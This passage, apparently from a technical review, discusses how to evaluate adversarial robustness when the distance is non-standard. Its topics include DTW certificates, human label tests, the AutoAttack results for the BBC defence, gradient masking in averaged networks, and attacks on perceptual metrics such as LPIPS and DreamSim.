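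A certificate with any radius above zero covers every change that affects only timing within the warping window, here up to four readings. But the ℓ2 ball then has to contain the whole band, which is possible only if the signal changes slowly. A single sharp heartbeat of height 1 has a band with R = 3 when w = 4, far above the maximum ℓ2 radius of 1.23, so it can't get any DTW guarantee at this noise level. Widening the warping window makes certification harder. On the server data, the share of certified windows fell from 83% at w = 2 to 71% at w = 10. More noise raises the limit on r but eventually harms detection. At σ = 2, the mean radius on the same data rose to 0.456 and F1 fell to 0.315.

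Liu and colleagues also attacked the COUTA detector within a DTW budget of 1.0. On the server data, F1 was 0.253 with no defence, 0.392 with an ℓ2-certified defence and 0.464 with theirs. On UCR-1, the corresponding scores were 0.084, 0.761 and 0.948. The DTW radius is computed after the detector has made its decision, so it can't have improved these scores, though Liu and colleagues take them as evidence that guarantees should use DTW. The improvement must come from other differences between the defences, such as using the median or removing noise before scoring. The budget of 1.0 was also far above the mean certified radii, so the test measured how well smoothing works in practice, not how much the certificate guarantees.

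A defender can check more directly whether the guarantee covers ordinary variation by recording normal behaviour repeatedly, computing DTW between the repeats with the same warping window, and counting how many of these distances fall within the corrected radius. If few do, the certificate is still valid but doesn't cover most ordinary variation.

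## Testing whether the distance was a sound choice

A model can do well under attack, or have a valid certificate, even if its distance allows changes that alter an input's meaning or excludes changes that an attacker would make. A defender can check for both faults by running the tests below in order. The label check comes first because accuracy under attack is hard to interpret if some altered inputs no longer fit their labels.

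### Do altered inputs keep their labels?

To test the distance, the defender runs the strongest available attack on the finished model at the full budget, mixes the altered inputs with originals and asks people to label them all. The distance or its budget fails if people choose the recorded label clearly less often for the altered inputs. Ordinary attacks make the test too easy to pass because they are designed to fool the model, not the viewer, so the mix should also include inputs altered to mislead people. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if people relabel none of 100 altered inputs, the true share they would relabel could still be about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 altered inputs, again with none relabelled.

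The answers participants can choose from also affect the result. Cao and colleagues tested ISAAC-K, a black-box attack on action recognition that moves only the joints that matter most for the label. They asked 80 people to choose between the original label and the model's wrong label for each movement, and 92.5% chose the original for the altered movements. But someone who recognised neither action might still have picked the original because the other label was absurd. A third option, "neither", would have made the test stricter.

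### Attacks under distances not used in training

Next, the defender tests the model on harmless changes that are large when measured by d. If accuracy stays high under attacks limited by d but drops sharply under these changes, the perturbation set leaves out changes it should include.

The lower-body attack by Cao and colleagues, for example, gives each skeleton sitting, crouching, kneeling or half-kneeling legs without querying the model. It fooled six recognition models between 5% and 37% of the time. The new posture is an enormous change when measured by joint positions, although most actions in the dataset involve only the upper body. Retraining one model on skeletons with a sitting posture cut the attack's success rate from 18% to 12%.

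Such a failure is evidence against d only if the change leaves the input's true label the same and an attacker could actually make it. The budgets for the different distances also have to be made comparable by matching them on something outside the model.

### Adaptive attacks: the case of BBC

A weak attack can make any distance look like a good choice. The clearest example is Bayesian Boundary Correction (BBC), Wang and Diao's extension of BEAT to photographs, which trains in the same way as BEAT but uses LPIPS as d. On CIFAR-10, it classified 93.7% of images correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD) with 50 steps. That is surprisingly high compared with the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained against attacks from the start and kept 73.7% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255.

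Wang and Diao then tried AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning by hand:

- **APGD-CE** is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- **A second APGD attack** uses a loss based on the gaps between the model's scores, which stays informative when the model is very confident.
- **FAB** looks for the nearest misclassified input instead of the worst one within the budget.
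- **Square** uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all of them. Wang and Diao found AutoAttack hard to defend against and tested two variants of BBC. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The other starts from a classifier that has also learned which images are likely (energy-based pretraining).

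| Version of BBC | Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | PGD, 50 steps | 93.7% |
| With noise | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 6.3% |
| With energy-based pretraining | AutoAttack | 15.5% |
| With energy-based pretraining | APGD-CE alone | 85.4% |
| With energy-based pretraining | Square alone | 44.8% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The pretrained variant does slightly better, but it loses much of BBC's appeal, which is that BBC can protect any existing classifier without retraining it.

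Wang and Diao attribute the failure to gaps in their sampling. BBC learns from altered inputs sampled near the data, and a strong attack can find misleading inputs in regions that no sample reached. This is plausible, but it suggests that more sampling won't solve the problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its ℓ∞ perturbation set has 2³⁰⁷² corners. Random samples cannot cover a set that large, and an attack needs to find only one misleading input in it.

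### Is BBC masking its gradients?

A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the misleading inputs. Wang and Diao deny that BBC does this. They point out that the adaptive SMART attack on body movement did only slightly better than the ordinary version. However, the adaptive attack's averaging can't restore a vanished gradient. Wang and Diao also report that the gradient, averaged over the attached networks, is close to zero.

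A small gradient doesn't prove masking, because a robust model's loss may also be nearly flat. But a robust model's loss stays low throughout the perturbation set, while a masked model's loss may be flat only around the original. Suppose two attached networks have losses (δ + 1)² and (δ − 1)² when the input moves by δ. At the original input, their gradients are +2 and −2, which average to zero. An attack that starts exactly there has no gradient to follow, even though the average loss, δ² + 1, doubles when the input moves by 1 in either direction. Starting from a random nearby point would solve the problem in this example.

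A small gradient alone would not stop PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, because each step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The attack fails if the computer rounds the gradient to zero or if the remaining signs point in directions that don't help the attack.

The AutoAttack results are strong evidence of gradient masking, at least in the pretrained variant. APGD-CE, which uses the network's gradients, left 85.4% of images correctly classified, while Square left only 44.8% without using them. An attacker with full access can also run Square, so APGD-CE missed many misleading inputs within the allowed distance.

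The second APGD attack and FAB together fooled the model on at least another 14.7% of images. Even if APGD-CE and Square had fooled it on completely different images, at least 30.2% would have withstood both (85.4 + 44.8 − 100), but only 15.5% withstood all four attacks.

Similar defences have failed for this reason before. Bayesian neural networks average over many possible parameter settings. Wang and Diao cite a proof by Carbone and colleagues that gradient attacks fail on these networks in the limit of very large networks and unlimited data. Carbone and colleagues also reported high accuracy under attack in experiments. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues corrected the code and re-ran those experiments on MNIST. Under 40-step PGD, accuracy was 2.2% rather than the reported 97.0% for one type of Bayesian network, and 0.1% rather than 93.8% for another.

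The original code had three faults. It converted the scores to probabilities twice, it let some scores grow so large that many gradients became zero, and it averaged the networks' gradients instead of attacking their average prediction. The last fault is easy to repeat with BBC or BEAT, which also average several networks. The next table compares two altered inputs for three networks.

| | Probability of the correct label in each network | Average probability | Average of the three losses |
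|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.0001, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.63 | 3.10 |
| Input B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

An attack that maximises the average loss selects A because one network is extremely wrong about it, even though the combined model still gets A right. An attack that maximises the loss of the average prediction selects B, which the combined model gets wrong if there are only two classes.

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the proof. They also trained their own Bayesian networks and found them no more robust than ordinary ones, with accuracies of 4% to 5% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255. This shows that a model with almost no robustness can still have near-zero gradients and high accuracy under PGD. It doesn't settle whether BBC is robust, since BBC also trains on altered inputs.

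Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the gradient during the attack, separately attacking a few fixed networks from the average, and increasing the budget until the model fails. With a large enough ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays high at that budget, the attack is faulty.

### What BBC's failure means for LPIPS

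The results don't show that LPIPS was a bad choice of d. PGD and AutoAttack both limit changes by ℓ∞, so the gap between APGD-CE and the full AutoAttack on the pretrained variant comes from the strength of the attack. To test LPIPS, a defender could compute it for the successful AutoAttack images and compare the values with those of the altered images used in training. If the values overlap, the defence failed within the region it was meant to cover. If the AutoAttack images have much higher values, training with LPIPS may have missed changes that people hardly notice. A defender could also train BBC with ℓ2 instead of LPIPS and run AutoAttack on both versions.

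### How strong are the tests for movement, video and prices?

BEAT's creators tested it against the black-box attack BASAR. Since 2024, researchers have also tested it with transfer attacks and another attack that queries the model, but not with a full equivalent of AutoAttack. Diao and colleagues' transfer attacks gave similar results on NTU60 and on HDM05, a motion-capture dataset. Attacks built on the unprotected MS-G3D fooled its BEAT-protected version 82% to 100% of the time, but fooled an MS-G3D trained with TRADES only 3% to 10% of the time.

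ISAAC-K uses only the label that the model returns. It moves each chosen coordinate up or down by the same amount and flips the direction of whole blocks of coordinates to find a smaller change that still fools the model. It also keeps bone lengths within 10% of the original and smooths the perturbation's direction between frames. Against six BEAT-protected models on two datasets, it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, almost exactly as often as without BEAT. For MS-G3D on NTU60, the average number of queries rose only from 27 to 30.

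ISAAC-K, though, could move a coordinate by up to 0.4 on a scale where the data run from 0 to 1, which is 80 cm if that scale covers two metres. The transfer attacks had a limit of 0.01, and the white-box SMART attack had a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Running all three under one limit would show whether the white-box attack misses inputs that the others find. Until then, the transfer results are better evidence against BEAT than ISAAC-K's near-perfect success rate is.

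Cao and colleagues also report that randomised smoothing protected at most 7% of recordings against ISAAC-K. But they counted a recording as protected only if the altered version lay within its certified radius. An attack with such a large budget will nearly always go beyond a small radius, even if the smoothed model still labels the recording correctly.

For video, the frequency-based method VFAT-WS has been tested against AutoAttack under an ℓ∞ limit. Plinskiy and colleagues adapt their attacks to each defence where they can, though their published comparison of defences leaves out the Square attack. Defences for price data have had weaker tests. Nehemya and colleagues retrained on one ready-made pattern, and the hedging networks were tested mainly against the kinds of attack used in their training.

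AutoAttack works with ℓp limits, so a defender who uses another distance has to assemble an equivalent:

1. Run a gradient attack from several random starting points, with at least two different losses.
2. Build altered inputs on an unprotected copy of the model and try them on the protected one.
3. Run a random search that proposes small changes, discards any that exceed the budget, and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake.
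4. Count an input as correct only if the model withstands everything.

The random search needs only the value of d, not its gradient. For a heart recording, it could try small delays and check the DTW distance, and for an order book, it could try new orders and check the capital they require.

### Asking people who would notice

An altered input can keep its label and still look wrong. If the attacker has to avoid suspicion, the defender should show altered inputs to whoever would normally see the data, such as a cardiologist or a security guard. A distance fails this test if observers pick out alterations that are small under that distance.

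The results of Cao and colleagues' other two tests are easy to misread. In one, people rated the naturalness of 30 original and 30 altered movements from 1 to 5. The difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and Cao and colleagues conclude that the attack keeps movements natural. But the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. It would be better to decide in advance how large a difference matters, and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large.

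In the other test, people watched an original and an altered movement together and chose the real one. They were right 32% of the time, whereas people who saw no difference would be right about half the time. Even if each of the 80 participants had judged only one pair, 32% would be more than three standard errors below 50%. So viewers probably could tell the movements apart but mistook the altered one for the original, possibly because the original recordings contain sensor jitter. Cao and colleagues take the result as a sign that the attack confuses viewers. It is a success for an attacker whose altered movements only need to look plausible, but it doesn't show that the change was imperceptible.

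### Attacking the distance itself

Attackers can also target the network inside a learned distance such as LPIPS. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), distances built on a network's features inherit those features' "sensitivity to adversarial perturbation".

This can go wrong in two ways, as a simple example shows. Suppose a distance uses a single feature, the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. The distance between the original and altered inputs is the size of the change in that sum.

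- Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight gives a distance of 30.7, whereas moving pixels by 0.01 in random directions typically gives about 0.6. A faint change can therefore score as very large.
- If half the pixels push the total up and half push it down, the distance is zero even when every pixel moves by 0.5. A glaring change can therefore score as nothing.

LPIPS uses many more features, so it is harder to fool, but its perturbation set can still exclude harmless changes and include harmful ones.

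Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested for scores that are too high. They used sets of three images, a reference and two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 in which everyone asked agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They then altered the closer version until the distance ranked it as farther. Comparing rankings avoids the problem that a 10% change means different things under different distances.

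Ghildyal and Liu found that every distance they tested was vulnerable, including older formulas and learned ones. In one example, PGD reversed the ranking of LPIPS with a typical change of about 2 out of 255 per pixel value, which people could not see. They also slightly bent images to fool LPIPS, and these images fooled other distances too, so keeping the choice of distance secret is weak protection.

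*LipSim* (2023) reports similar results for DreamSim, another learned distance. Altering the reference image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 halved DreamSim's agreement with people, and a distance of 2.0 reduced it to zero. Spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 0.5 changes each pixel value by only a third of one brightness step out of 255.

The defender can look for scores that are too low by keeping d within the budget, making the change as large as possible by some other measure, and showing the result to people. For a heart monitor that uses DTW, the search could maximise the change in the intervals between beats. It would soon find the irregular rhythm that DTW places at a distance of zero from a regular one.

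Robust versions of these distances reduce the problem. E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the images, and *R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the distance itself. Neither gives a proof. *LipSim* does, by using a network φ whose output can never change by more than its input:

$$\|\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)\|_2\le\|a-b\|_2$$

Suppose the distance between two images is the ℓ2 gap between their outputs under φ, and two distorted images lie 0.3 and 0.5 from the reference. Altering the closer one by less than 0.2 cannot reverse their order, because its distance from the reference can grow by at most the size of the alteration.

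This bound prevents small changes from scoring too high, but large changes can still score too low. For example, a network that gives the same output for every image satisfies the bound, yet its distance is always zero. The defender should therefore combine a bounded distance with a separate cap on the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the change. These robust distances are for images, and a version for joint movements or heart recordings would first need a large set of human comparisons for that kind of data.

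### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People give altered inputs a new label | The budget is too large, or d ignores something that determines the label | Lower ε, and change d if harmless variation no longer fits |
| Accuracy collapses under harmless changes that d scores as large | The perturbation set is too narrow | Change d or train on a second set as well |
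| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack under the same limit | Gradient masking | Attack the average prediction, use several losses and report accuracy against all attacks together |
| Accuracy stays high at an enormous budget | The attack is faulty | Check the gradients, add random starts and take more steps |
| Observers notice changes that d scores as small | d ignores a visible feature, such as jitter | Add a term for that feature if the attacker has to avoid notice |
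| An invisible change raises d sharply, or an obvious one hardly raises it | The learned distance is easy to fool | Use a robust version and cap the size of the change |
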